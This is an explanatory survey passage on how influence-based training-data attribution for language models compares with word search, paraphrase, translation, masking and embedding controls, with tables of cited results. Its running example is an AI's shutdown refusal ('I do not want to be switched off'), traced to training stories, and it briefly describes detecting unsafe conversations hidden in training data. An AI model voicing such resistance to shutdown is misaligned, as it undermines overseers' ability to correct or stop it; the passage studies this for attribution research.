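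Choosing the best of several gradient methods gives that column an advantage, and the choice of method affects the comparison with BM25. Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines on swapped answers, but their results include exceptions. On the 8-billion-parameter model, plain gradient products had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.30, compared with 0.83 for BM25. On Pythia-1B, EK-FAC scored 0.766, slightly below BM25's 0.771.

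### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as success. BM25 usually does better at finding documents that state a fact, while gradient methods usually do better at finding documents that change the model's answer. The clearest case is LESS, a variant of gradient similarity, in Jiao and colleagues' test on real facts. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.01, so it hardly ever placed a supporting sentence near the top. Yet retraining without its top ten examples left fewer correct answers than retraining without BM25's top ten. The comparison would be stronger if it included retraining without ten random examples.

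*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for whole generated sentences instead of one-word answers. The researchers found that removing the documents their gradient-based method ranked highest and retraining had a stronger effect than doing the same with BM25's top documents.

How much wording is shared also varies with the design of the test. A factual query is little more than two names and a relation, and a sentence that states the fact will nearly always contain both names, so BM25 is almost ideal for finding it. Swapping the answers removes one of the two matches, because the sentence about caciocavallo shares "Canada" with the query about Ferrero, but not the subject.

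This makes the comparison harder for BM25, but doesn't necessarily make it a test of meaning. The query and the altered example still have the same answer, and gradient methods favour documents in which the model must predict the same next token. Chen and colleagues saw this in TracIn's results. For the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", the second result was a list of states where something is found, with "Maryland" blanked out. The missing word was the only relevant thing it shared with the query. Favouring such documents is an error when looking for a supporting sentence, but could be an advantage when looking for examples that taught the model a false answer.

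The size of the candidate pool also affects the results. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with about 300 competing sentences per query, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, similar to what Park and colleagues had reported. Against all 19.6 million sentences, it was 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to TRAK's choice of output function and its lack of normalisation. Normalisation alone raised the mean reciprocal rank of a simpler gradient method on web passages from 0.003 to 0.252. Any comparison with BM25 therefore tests only one version of influence on one candidate pool.

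Yu and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks differ in several of these respects at once, so one can't attribute a reversed result to any single cause. The kind of query also matters. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on grammar, BM25 found every relevant sentence for reflexive pronouns such as "herself", but it did worse than the best attribution method for most other phenomena.

In one test that goes beyond facts, Jiao and colleagues showed that influence scores can be high for examples that resemble the target but teach the opposite behaviour. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method could find them. They then added conversations that resemble the unsafe ones in subject and style, but in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. On the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS's score for ranking the unsafe conversations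 first fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect, because it ranked many of the refusals among the unsafe examples. The score for WildGuard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

### Reading the documents on which the rankings disagree

Even clearly beating BM25 does not show that influence is abstract, because a document can change the answer for a shallow reason. When Chang and colleagues traced the answer that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top document was about a different man named Alemayehu. For the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top document was a recording note for an orchestra from Amsterdam. Neither document states the relevant fact, but each shares a word with the query. Overall, 62 per cent of TrackStar's top documents contained at least part of the answer's name.

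Chang and colleagues also found that the top documents were more likely to state the fact as models grew and as training went on. For factual queries, then, the top documents for larger models may be closer to what a word search would find, the reverse of the trend Grosse and colleagues describe for open-ended queries.

Reading the documents on which the two rankings disagree makes the comparison more informative. Documents with a high BM25 score but little influence are natural decoys. For Anders and colleagues' query about opening locked doors, BM25's third result was an irrelevant document about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, but EK-FAC ranked it 9,772nd. EK-FAC's ranking evidently did not just reproduce BM25's here.

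Documents with high influence and a low BM25 score are candidates for abstract influence, although many will be noise. For example, TrackStar's top result for the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was a page about a video-game podcast. The query about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema is more promising. Its top passage states that he was born in Amsterdam, which supports the answer only if the model connects the city with the language. But the passage presumably also contains his name, and a researcher would have to change or remove the name to measure how much of the score depends on it.

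## Paraphrase and translation controls

A researcher who suspects that a document scores highly only because of its wording can reword it and recompute the score. This is a more direct test than comparing rankings with BM25, because the researcher decides which words change and tries to keep the meaning fixed. But the new score is hard to interpret without scores for texts that combine wording and meaning in other ways.

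### Varying words and meaning separately

The complete design uses four versions of one text. For the invented query "I do not want to be switched off", they might be:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Original: "I do not want to be switched off tonight," the robot said. | Decoy: "I do not want the radio to be switched off tonight," the robot said. |
| Different words | Paraphrase: The machine begged them to leave its power running. | Unrelated text: The baker folded egg whites into the batter. |

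Suppose the original scores 10, the paraphrase 2, the decoy 2 and the unrelated text 1. Compared with the unrelated text, matching only the wording or only the meaning adds 1 point, while matching both adds 9. Comparing the original with only the paraphrase would suggest that wording accounts for 8 of the 10 points, and comparing it with only the decoy would suggest that meaning accounts for 8. If the scores were 10, 6, 5 and 1 instead, the two effects would add up. Changing the words would lower the score by 4 points whether or not the meaning stayed the same, and changing the meaning would lower it by 5 points whatever the words.

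The decoy, a misleading text with the same words, is often the hardest version to write. Yu and colleagues' decoys almost eliminated TRAK's results on invented functions. They left decoys out of their test on sorting rules because each rule had its own vocabulary, which made decoys difficult to write.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a benchmark with nearly all of these versions. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They also added paraphrases, as well as texts that put the same facts in a new context and "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the test questions. They trained nine language models on this material, asked them the questions, and checked how often a method placed a document that supports the answer in its top ten.

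The experiments tested search methods and trained rankers, not influence functions, so the results don't show how influence scores behave. They do show how much a method's success can depend on phrasing. The best of eleven search methods succeeded for 56 per cent of plainly worded questions but only 12 per cent of questions reworded to be indirect. Some of that drop may come from the models giving worse answers to indirect questions. The eleven methods didn't include BM25, and the only one that purely measures word overlap approximates Jaccard similarity, which is biased against long documents.

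### Rewording the query or the document

Rewording the query leaves the real training documents unchanged and shows which of them made a differently phrased answer more likely. It produces a new ranking of the whole candidate pool, with little extra computation if the researcher scores all the queries in one scan, as Grosse and colleagues did.

The drawback is that the model did not write the new answer, so it may give an awkward synonym a very low probability. That one word could then dominate the ranking, as "Nickelback" may have done in the smallest model's results. A researcher could reduce this risk by sampling many of the model's answers to the same prompt and keeping those that make the same point in different words.

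Rewording the document keeps the query fixed. The model never trained on the new version, so that version's score estimates the effect of adding it to the training data. However, the model may already predict the original's words well because it trained on them, which makes their gradients small. The new version could then score as high as the original even if part of the original's influence depended on wording. Scoring two new versions, one close to the original's wording and one far from it, avoids this problem. The sentences about Zorald Pfaff also avoided it because they were all new to the model.

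The estimated effect of adding a reworded document may also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an earlier project that used influence functions to choose and edit training examples. The edits reliably changed behaviour only in vision models, and their effects shrank when training continued longer.

### Graded paraphrases of three texts

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested reworded queries on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained on the Pile, a public collection of texts from 16 domains, without its copyrighted material. Their main method is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides credit among contributors by averaging how much each one adds to every possible group of the others. An exact calculation would require retraining the model many times, so they estimate each document's credit at every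 training step and add up the results.

The first-order version of the estimate works like TracIn, but instead of several saved checkpoints it uses every step at which the model trains on the document. The second-order version also accounts for the other documents in the same training step, so near-copies split the estimated influence.

The researchers took three passages from the training data: a Wikipedia text about a band, a CNN article on Barack Obama's election, and a university web page about the chemical company BASF. They asked GPT-4 to write four new texts from each passage, used these as queries, and recorded where the original passage ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The table gives the average over the three passages.

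| Query | What GPT-4 did | Data Shapley, first order | Data Shapley, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | Wrote a creative-writing instruction to precede the unchanged passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | Paraphrased the passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Significant paraphrase | Made the paraphrase look less like the original | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
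| Similar topic | Wrote a new instruction and answer on a loosely related topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a training text contributes significantly even to a complete rewrite that keeps only its topic. They argue that some owners of training data should therefore receive royalties even for outputs that don't closely resemble their texts.

The paraphrases don't show that influence survives without shared words, because a plain word search found the originals more easily than any gradient method did. The significant paraphrases keep nearly all the names and numbers, such as the band members, the titles of forthcoming songs and the years of two Nobel prizes. The one based on the CNN article repeats a *New York Times* headline word for word.

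The similar-topic texts are more informative, though they aren't paraphrases. For the passage about the band, GPT-4 wrote a story about a classical violinist who plays with a jazz group. The story shares the original's theme of musicians combining styles but none of its facts. On average, the originals still ranked in the top 0.1 per cent by influence function and higher by Data Shapley, while BM25 ranked them far lower. This is reasonable evidence that gradient scores can detect something that a word search misses.

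Shared format may explain part of the original's high ranking for the similar-topic version. The similar-topic version of the CNN article is about same-sex marriage, but it follows the original almost sentence by sentence. In both, the *New York Times* announces the news the next morning, a second newspaper adds its view, people weep, and even opponents acknowledge the moment. The experiment also did not include an unrelated query as a control. Some training texts have large gradients and rank highly for almost any query, so an original might also have ranked in the top few hundred for a text about gardening.

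The averages cover only three passages, so one poor rank can change them considerably. Wang and colleagues calculated the influence function from only the model's last linear layers, and using the whole network might give a different result.

Another problem with the argument about royalties is that a passage can rank high without contributing much. The passage about the band could rank 146th for the violinist story and still have barely raised the story's probability.

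The model is much smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. For that model, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the query. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about large models. But if influence without shared words is rarer in small models, even a hint of it in this one is surprising. The result seems worth testing again with more passages, decoys and unrelated queries.

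### Translated queries and model size

Translation removes nearly all shared words, including many that survive a paraphrase. Grosse and colleagues tried it on two queries, the shutdown refusal and a simple factual statement. For each of their four models, they took the ten English passages that most influenced each English query. Then they translated the queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and scored the same passages against the translations.

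In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages, which the researchers didn't translate, had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually with model size and was greatest in the 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers show the scores only as shades of colour, so readers can't work out what share of the influence survived translation.

Grosse and colleagues present the translation result as evidence that larger models generalise better across languages. It also controls for the wording of the shutdown query, which had no other such control. Apart from the labels "Human" and "Assistant", the Korean version contains no English words. If the story about Hal keeps some of its influence on the Korean refusal, that remaining influence can't come from English phrases such as "I enjoy".

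The comparison between model sizes is harder to interpret because each model had its own ten passages. The small model's passages ranked highly because of words such as "existing", so they unsurprisingly lost their influence on a Korean text. The small model may also know very little Korean or Turkish, in which case English passages would have no influence on the translations however abstractly it represented English. Testing the same thematic passages on all four models would remove the difference in passages, and reporting how well each model predicts the translated text would show how much the difference in language knowledge matters.

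Some drop in influence is likely even if wording doesn't matter. The researchers chose the ten passages because they had the highest scores out of millions, and scores that extreme are usually due in part to estimation error. These passages would tend to score lower on any other query, including a close English paraphrase. To control for this, one could choose the passages with one phrasing of the query, then compare their scores on two other phrasings, one in English and one translated.

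In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) held meaning constant in a different way. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on tasks that included judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Each training example for this task had counterparts with the same meaning in four other languages. They then used TracIn to find the most influential training examples for each test item.

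In one test item, two Spanish sentences list a man's professional memberships in different orders. The three most influential examples were in German, English and French, and each also reordered a list without changing its meaning. The English and French examples were translations of each other, and translation barely changed the influence score in this case (2.08 and 2.04). However, both versions contain the same company names, such as UBS and Heineken. The model also only had to choose between two labels, and a shared label can make gradients similar.

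*OWL*, a study of whether language models recognise books across languages, found that GPT-4o could name the title and author for 69 per cent of newly translated excerpts, but could fill in masked character names only 6 per cent of the time. This suggests that large models can carry some content from one language to another, which makes translation a fair test for them, although precise details seem to transfer less well. The study did not trace the answers to training documents.

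### Checking the rewording

A rewording is useful as a control only if the words have really changed. The simplest check is to run BM25 with the reworded text and see whether it still finds the original. Researchers can replace names and numbers with others, unless those are the answer being traced. Translations can still share words with the original through cognates. A French version of the shutdown refusal might use "existence", for instance, which is spelled the same in English. Korean and Turkish are better choices because they share far fewer words with English. It helps to count overlap in the model's tokens as well as in whole words.

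A paraphrase or translation also has to keep the original meaning. The significant paraphrase of Wang and colleagues' BASF passage leaves out that the company bought the process it was developing. Automatic translation can introduce worse errors. One of Choenni and colleagues' training examples refers to a man's sisters, Roberta and Christina, but the Korean version calls them his father. If a text loses influence after such a change, the drop may come from the changed meaning rather than the new wording. People who haven't seen the scores should rate how well each rewording preserves the meaning, and the researcher should discard those with poor ratings before calculating any influence.

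Machine-written paraphrases can also share a recognisable style. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports on classifiers trained to identify which of eight language models wrote a text. The best classifier trained on English identified the right model for 45 per cent of Persian texts, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. Stylistic features alone gave only 15 per cent, so translation seems to remove much of a model's style but not everything that identifies it. If a language model wrote the query, a paraphrase by the same model might therefore score highly for reasons other than meaning.

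Translated documents might instead lose influence because they read oddly. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that machine-translated text forms a "dialect" that depends on the source language, and that models trained on it predict native English less well. Researchers can allow for this by translating the original into another language and back, which adds some of the same oddities while keeping many of its words. For paraphrases, they can have the same model rewrite the decoy and the unrelated text.

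Bilingual documents also complicate translation tests. If a researcher translates the query and ranks the whole pool again, a bilingual page can match both versions by its words alone. In Grosse and colleagues' study, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 on a query that asked for a translation into Mandarin. With each Mandarin sentence placed first, the passage scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone. Most of the 0.030 could therefore come from Mandarin text matching Mandarin text.

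Such documents may still have affected the model. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that parallel texts help a model learn to translate. But high scores for these documents on a translated query are not evidence that influence has crossed from one language to another, so researchers should score these documents separately.

### What the results allow one to claim

Influence will often survive rewording only in part. With the unrelated text as the baseline, the share that survives is

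$$R = \frac{S_{\text{reworded}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

where $S$ is the influence score of each version. In the two invented cases above, the paraphrase keeps 1/9 of the original's influence (11 per cent) and 5/9 (56 per cent). The formula also works for a translated document. What a high or low result means depends on the control:

| Control | If the influence stays high | If the influence falls to the baseline |
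|---|---|---|
| Reword the query | The documents' influence does not depend on the answer's exact words. A shared topic, format or style may still explain it. | The ranking depended on the wording, or the model gives the new wording too low a probability for a fair test. |
| Reword the document | Adding the same content in other words should have a similar effect, if the estimate is right. | The score needs some of the original words. This is not a sign of shallow matching if those words carry the content, as names often do. |
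| Translate either one | The influence does not depend on the words of one language, provided that names and bilingual documents are not responsible. | Very little, unless the model handles the second language well. |
| Use a decoy | Shared words or format are enough to produce a high score. | Shared words and format are not enough, but they may still be necessary. |

Ranks alone aren't enough to calculate $R$, because a passage can fall from 1st to 32nd place after losing either a little of its score or most of it. Wang and colleagues' results have this limitation. Averaging $R$ over many passages and reporting the spread would show how much influence depends on wording and how much that varies between passages.

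## Masking shared words and scoring token by token

A paraphrase changes a whole text at once, so a fall in influence does not show which words were responsible. Masking removes the contribution of only the words that the query and the document share, and the researcher then checks how much of the score remains. The method that needs the least computation starts by splitting the score among the document's tokens.

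### How a score splits among tokens

The document's gradient is a sum with one term, $g_t$, for each token position $t$, so the influence score splits in the same way:

$$I(d) = \sum_t I_t(d), \qquad I_t(d) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} g_t$$

Each part $I_t$ is a token-level score that estimates how much one position's share of the training update would raise the log-probability of the completion.

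Some attribution methods do not allow a document's score to be split by token. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, shows that token-level scores add up to the document's score for gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC, but does not claim this for every method in the library. Yu and colleagues could not compute token-level scores for the standard version of TRAK, because its random projection mixes all the positions together.

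A token-level score differs from the effect of deleting the token. In the robot story ("I do not want to be switched off tonight," the robot said), attention has mixed the earlier words into the activation at "tonight", so the score for "tonight" depends partly on "switched off". It also depends on the words that follow, because the layer's output at "tonight" helps to predict them. Deleting "switched" would therefore change the scores of most other words in the sentence. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a network that gathers a sentence's information at its punctuation marks. A full stop could then receive a high score even though removing it would make little difference.

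The scores are also offset by one position. A model predicts each token at the position before it, so when a passage is influential because it teaches the model to write "George" after "President", the high score appears on "President". To remove the influence of a shared word, a researcher should drop both the position where the model reads it and the position where the model predicts it.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a different token-level score, which compares the log-probability of each token in a training document under updated versions of the model. This ties the score to the token the model has to predict, which removes the offset. But a token's probability still depends on the words before it, so this score doesn't isolate a word from its context either. The score is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the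 probability rose or fell.

### Four ways to mask

Researchers can remove the contribution of shared words at different stages of the calculation.

| Mask | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Drop shared tokens from the summed score | The scores at those positions | The context that the shared words supply to every other position |
| Drop shared tokens from the loss | The part of the update that comes from predicting them | The same context, and updates at their positions that help to predict later words |
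| Replace shared tokens in the text | The words themselves, both as context and as something to predict | Clues in the surrounding text, plus a placeholder that may itself produce large gradients |
| Leave out the embedding and output layers | The two places where identical tokens match by construction | The effect of shared words on all the layers in between |

Dropping tokens from the summed score takes the least compute because it needs no new gradients. Masking the loss suits words that belong to a fixed format. In a test on real facts, Yu and colleagues masked the loss on the markers that frame every answer, since the model predicts them almost perfectly. The markers stayed in the model's input.

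Replacing words is the most thorough option, but no replacement is obviously neutral. Grosse and colleagues erased an input token by setting its embedding to zero, and said they had not found a satisfying way to define erasure for inputs.

Yeh and colleagues took 40 comments that a BERT classifier had wrongly labelled as toxic or non-toxic and, for each, found the 200 training comments that most favoured the mistake according to their embedding-layer score. They replaced only the word most harmful to the prediction in each training comment with a padding marker, then retrained the classifier. It labelled the test comment correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent after deleting 50 whole comments. Retraining on unchanged data corrected the label 30 per cent of the time, because the mistakes were borderline. Much of these training comments' influence therefore seems to have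 come from single words. A stronger test would also have replaced a random word in each of the same comments.

Leaving the embedding and output tables out of the score does not fully mask shared words. In the decoy tests by Yu and colleagues, the scores excluded both tables, yet decoys that copied the query's template still outranked the right documents. Two texts that call for the same next token can produce similar gradients in the layers below the output, even when the score leaves out the output layer.

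### Two masks on the running example

Suppose the query "I do not want to be switched off" gives the robot story an influence score of 10. The eight shared words account for 7.6 of this, "tonight" for 0.4, "the" for 0.3, "robot" for 1.2 and "said" for 0.5. The table compares two masks, again with invented numbers.

| Document | Original score | Shared words dropped from the sum | Shared words replaced in the text |
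|---|---|---|---|
| Robot story | 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Prisoner's plea | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pump manual | 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the first mask, the robot story still scores more than twice as high as the recipe. Replacing the shared words lowers its score to 1.1, so most of what remained depended on those words as context. The remainder therefore can't all be attributed to the story's theme, even though half of it falls on "robot".

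Even so, the second result doesn't show that the influence was shallow. The masked story consists of eight placeholders followed by "tonight," the robot said. It no longer expresses a wish to go on existing, so its score would fall to the baseline whether the influence came from shared words or from meaning. No mask can separate the two when the shared words state the meaning. The only evidence for meaning in this table is the plea, which shares no words with the query and still scores twice as high as the recipe.

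Masking is more informative for long passages. If a page about a robot's fear of death repeats the query's wording in only one sentence, a researcher can mask that sentence and leave the theme intact. Masking the same number of randomly chosen unshared words is a useful control. If that lowers the score as much as masking the shared words did, the drop was not specific to the shared words.

### Influence between texts with few shared words

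Another way to control for shared words is to look only at documents that have almost none in common with the query. Such documents can influence the query through the embedding layer only via the few tokens they do share, such as the start and end markers. Yeh and colleagues point out that the gradient for a marker passes back through all the higher layers, so it can reflect the meaning of the rest of the text.

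Three pairs of sentences illustrate this. One goes from "I think he is very annoying" to "I don't like him", and another from finding reading "pretty boring" to not loving to read. The third is about a girl who started playing the piano early. The start and end markers gave a similarity of 1.15 between the first two pairs and −0.05 between the first and third. In all three pairs, the second sentence follows from the first, so a shared label alone doesn't explain the difference.

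The main test used comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each of 40 test comments, the researchers considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments with the least word overlap. They measured overlap with TF-IDF, which gives common words little weight. Then they removed up to 100 of the most helpful comments, retrained ten times and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct label.

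With the word embeddings frozen during training, removing the comments selected by the embedding score lowered this probability by 0.018. The drop was 0.006 for TracIn on the last layer and 0.008 for a score based only on the start and end markers. When the researchers excluded all common tokens from the embedding score, the probability rose by 0.003, so stop words and punctuation seem to have helped too. These effects are small compared with the fall of 0.100 when the researchers could choose from all the training comments, and they are only a few times the standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.005.

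When the embeddings were trainable, as they are in normal fine-tuning, removing the chosen comments did not lower the probability for any method. Yeh and colleagues conclude that no method could find influential examples without word overlap. They explain that two words may start with similar embeddings and grow apart during training. If a training comment contains "boring" but not "dull", only the embedding of "boring" changes. With frozen embeddings, what the later layers learn from one word can carry over to the other.

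This result favours the sceptical view that the model learned mainly from texts with the same words, because it comes from retraining and not just from scores. But the classifier was a two-layer version of BERT, which had little capacity for abstract representations, so a test with large models could come out differently. The comments with the least overlap may also have been the least related in meaning, and the methods may have missed some comments that mattered.

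Chat-formatted documents share the markers that open each speaker's turn, so masking every shared token would mask these too. This would remove the overlap in format, but it could also remove positions where the network represents the meaning of the whole text. Reporting the score with and without the markers would show how much they affect it.

### Invented facts, repeats and decoys

Masking methods are easier to judge when the right documents are known in advance. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) of Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts. These facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data, so the model could only have learned the answers from the fine-tuning documents.

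The first task uses the fifty invented functions from the decoy tests. The researchers added the function names and the values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. A language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. The documents demonstrate each function only on inputs outside the range 1 to 100, while the queries use inputs inside it, so the model could not answer by repeating a sentence it had seen.

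In the second task, each rule sorts one category of objects into a Cedar or a Birch queue according to one of four properties. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch and other luggage goes to Cedar. The queries use a noun that doesn't appear in the documents, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase", and a new combination of properties.

The researchers varied the number of differently worded documents stating each fact from one to fifty. For the functions, they also made the version with one decoy per document, each a single line in the query's wording. They measured recall as the share of a fact's documents ranked in the top n, where n is the number of documents that state the fact.

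| Task | Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Functions | 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Functions with decoys | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Functions with decoys | 50 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Sorting rules | 3 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01 or 0.02. BM25 does well on both tasks because the function names and the properties in the rules are distinctive words that occur in both the queries and the right documents.

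Yu and colleagues argue that recall falls with repetition because averaging over a whole document dilutes the evidence from the few tokens that state the fact. The fall could also have other causes. The researchers kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were fifty. Compression also caused some of TRAK's fall, since a version that kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000 had a recall of 0.51 with fifty documents.

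Copying the query's wording was only one reason the decoys won. They were also about 12 tokens long, compared with about 250 for the other documents, and the standard score divides by length. For EK-FAC, summing the token-level scores instead of averaging them raised recall with decoys from 0.06 to 0.44 (averaged over the different numbers of documents). TRAK also multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability that the model assigns to its tokens. That factor was about 0.2 for the decoys and less than 0.01 for the right documents, which the model had nearly memorised, so the decoys received roughly twenty times the weight. Decoys used to test for lexical overlap should match the genuine documents in length and in how well the model predicts them.

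### Tokens that the model already predicts

The weight that disadvantaged the right documents also affects individual tokens. The ordinary training loss, or cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token that actually came next. Yu and colleagues compare it with a loss based on the odds of that token, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $p$ changes by a small amount $dp$, the first loss changes by $-dp/p$ and the second by $-dp/\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size:

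$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The cross-entropy gradient for a token is the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.8 at $p = 0.2$. After fine-tuning, the model confidently predicts the value of an invented function wherever a document states it, so the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the score, and less predictable words dominate it. The log-odds loss removes this factor.

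The researchers combined this change with a new way of adding up the scores. Instead of averaging all the token-level scores in a document, they averaged only the ten highest. For plain gradient similarity on the functions with decoys and fifty documents per function, the two changes had the following effect on recall:

| Loss | Average over all tokens | Average over the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
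| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across tasks and settings, the combination raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. But TrackStar's recall was still only 0.13 on the functions with decoys, and EK-FAC, the best gradient method on the sorting rules, reached only 0.55 on those rules. In a separate test that removed documents about real facts and retrained the model, the log-odds loss also helped, but keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference.

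This correction makes attribution more accurate on the benchmark without making it more abstract. On the functions, it put the value the query asks for into the top ten positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, compared with at most 1.3 times under cross-entropy. The score therefore concentrates on a token the document shares with the query's completion. A mask that dropped all shared tokens would remove the evidence the correction brings out.

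The perfect recall in the table may also depend partly on repetition. Each genuine document demonstrates its function on several inputs, so it states the value several times, while a decoy states it once. Averaging ten tokens would favour the genuine document even if the score ignored the function's name. Decoys of the same length that repeat the value just as often, but for a different function, would test whether the score ignores the name.

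### Whether an invented fact can test abstraction

When facts are invented, researchers know where the model learned them. But a new function name has no synonym, so any document that teaches the function has to use the name or link to it in some other way. In CATT, every correct document contains the function's name, and each value belongs to only one function. A word search therefore finds nearly all the correct documents, so a gradient method cannot show that it detects anything beyond shared words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future datasets should make text overlap a less reliable shortcut.

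The benchmark could penalise abstract influence. Each of the fifty functions returns a single fixed value whatever the input, so documents about one function may help the model learn how the others work. A method that detected this influence would give credit to documents about all the functions, and the benchmark would count most of them as mistakes. Low recall therefore does not prove that a method only matches words.

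Failures on invented facts are still informative. If a method can't find a document that shares a distinctive name with the query and taught the model the answer, there is less reason to trust it when it ranks a thematically related passage first. But the test conditions are unusual. Fine-tuning on the functions with decoys cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5 to 19.7 per cent (guessing would give 11.1). A model changed this much by a thousand short documents may not resemble one trained on hundreds of millions of web pages.

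The sorting rules come closer to testing abstraction. With fifty documents per rule, the model answered 96 per cent of the queries correctly, so it evidently connected "valise" with what it had learned about suitcases. However, the queries repeat the documents' words for the properties, such as "torn" and "red strap". The researchers could have used synonyms such as "ripped" in the queries, since they had banned them from the documents. If the model answered these queries correctly while BM25 fell to chance, shared vocabulary would no longer identify the right documents. A gradient score that still found them, and ranked them above decoys containing the query's new words, would be much better evidence of abstract influence than perfect recall on names that a word search can find.

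## Comparing influence with embedding similarity

Even if influence scores find relevant documents that BM25 misses, they may be detecting only a shared subject, which a search based on embeddings can also do. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Embedding similarity, the closeness of two such lists, depends only on the two texts and that network, so it doesn't measure what caused a model's output. If blind raters find the top-attributed passages far more relevant to the query than BM25's, but no more relevant than the passages nearest to the query in an embedding space, their ratings give no reason to think that the influence scores found causes.

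*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model designed so that users can trace its outputs to training data. The paper's procedure for diagnosing and correcting a behaviour includes retrieving similar training data. This is a sensible way to find texts to inspect, but a similar text may not have contributed to the output.

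### Hidden states and external embedding models

One baseline compares texts using the hidden states of the model under study, the activations that pass from layer to layer. RepSim (representation similarity) compares the final layer's hidden states at the last token of each text. Some researchers average the hidden states over all tokens instead. The other baseline uses an external embedding model, a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

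An external embedding model, like a word search, provides a fixed ranking to compare with influence rankings across model sizes. RepSim's ranking changes with the model being studied and can reflect what that model learned in training, including fine-tuning.

RepSim also resembles part of a gradient score. In a linear layer, each pair of tokens contributes an input match times an output match to the gradient score. The final hidden states are, roughly, the inputs to the output layer, so RepSim resembles the input match for a single pair of positions, without the output match.

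RepSim and the gradient score are both sound calculations, but they can rank stories in opposite orders because they measure different things. In the earlier example of a machine afraid of being switched off, the assumed activations give a cosine similarity with the query of 0.45 for the radio story and 0.95 for the robot story, so RepSim would rank the robot story first. The gradient score ranked the radio story first because that story and the query both continue with "off".

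### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose influence ranks five documents in the order A, B, C, D, E, and embedding similarity ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between document $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of documents. Four documents have moved by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

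Kendall's $\tau$ instead compares how the two methods order each pair. They put eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so $\tau$ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in the same order, here 80 per cent. Without ties, it equals $(1+\tau)/2$.

The overlap between the top documents depends on the cut-off. Influence and embedding similarity have the same top two documents in opposite order, so their overlap is 100 per cent at a cut-off of two and zero at a cut-off of one. Rank-biased overlap doesn't require a cut-off because it takes a weighted average of the overlaps at every depth. It gives more weight to the top ranks, which suits claims about top-attributed documents.

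### Twelve methods in four families

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods, grouped by the information each uses.

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Plain gradient products, gradients scaled to length one, gradients adjusted as in LESS, influence functions |
| The model's internal states | RepSim, average of the final hidden states, a summary of attention patterns |
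| External embeddings | Two embedding models with 8 billion parameters each |
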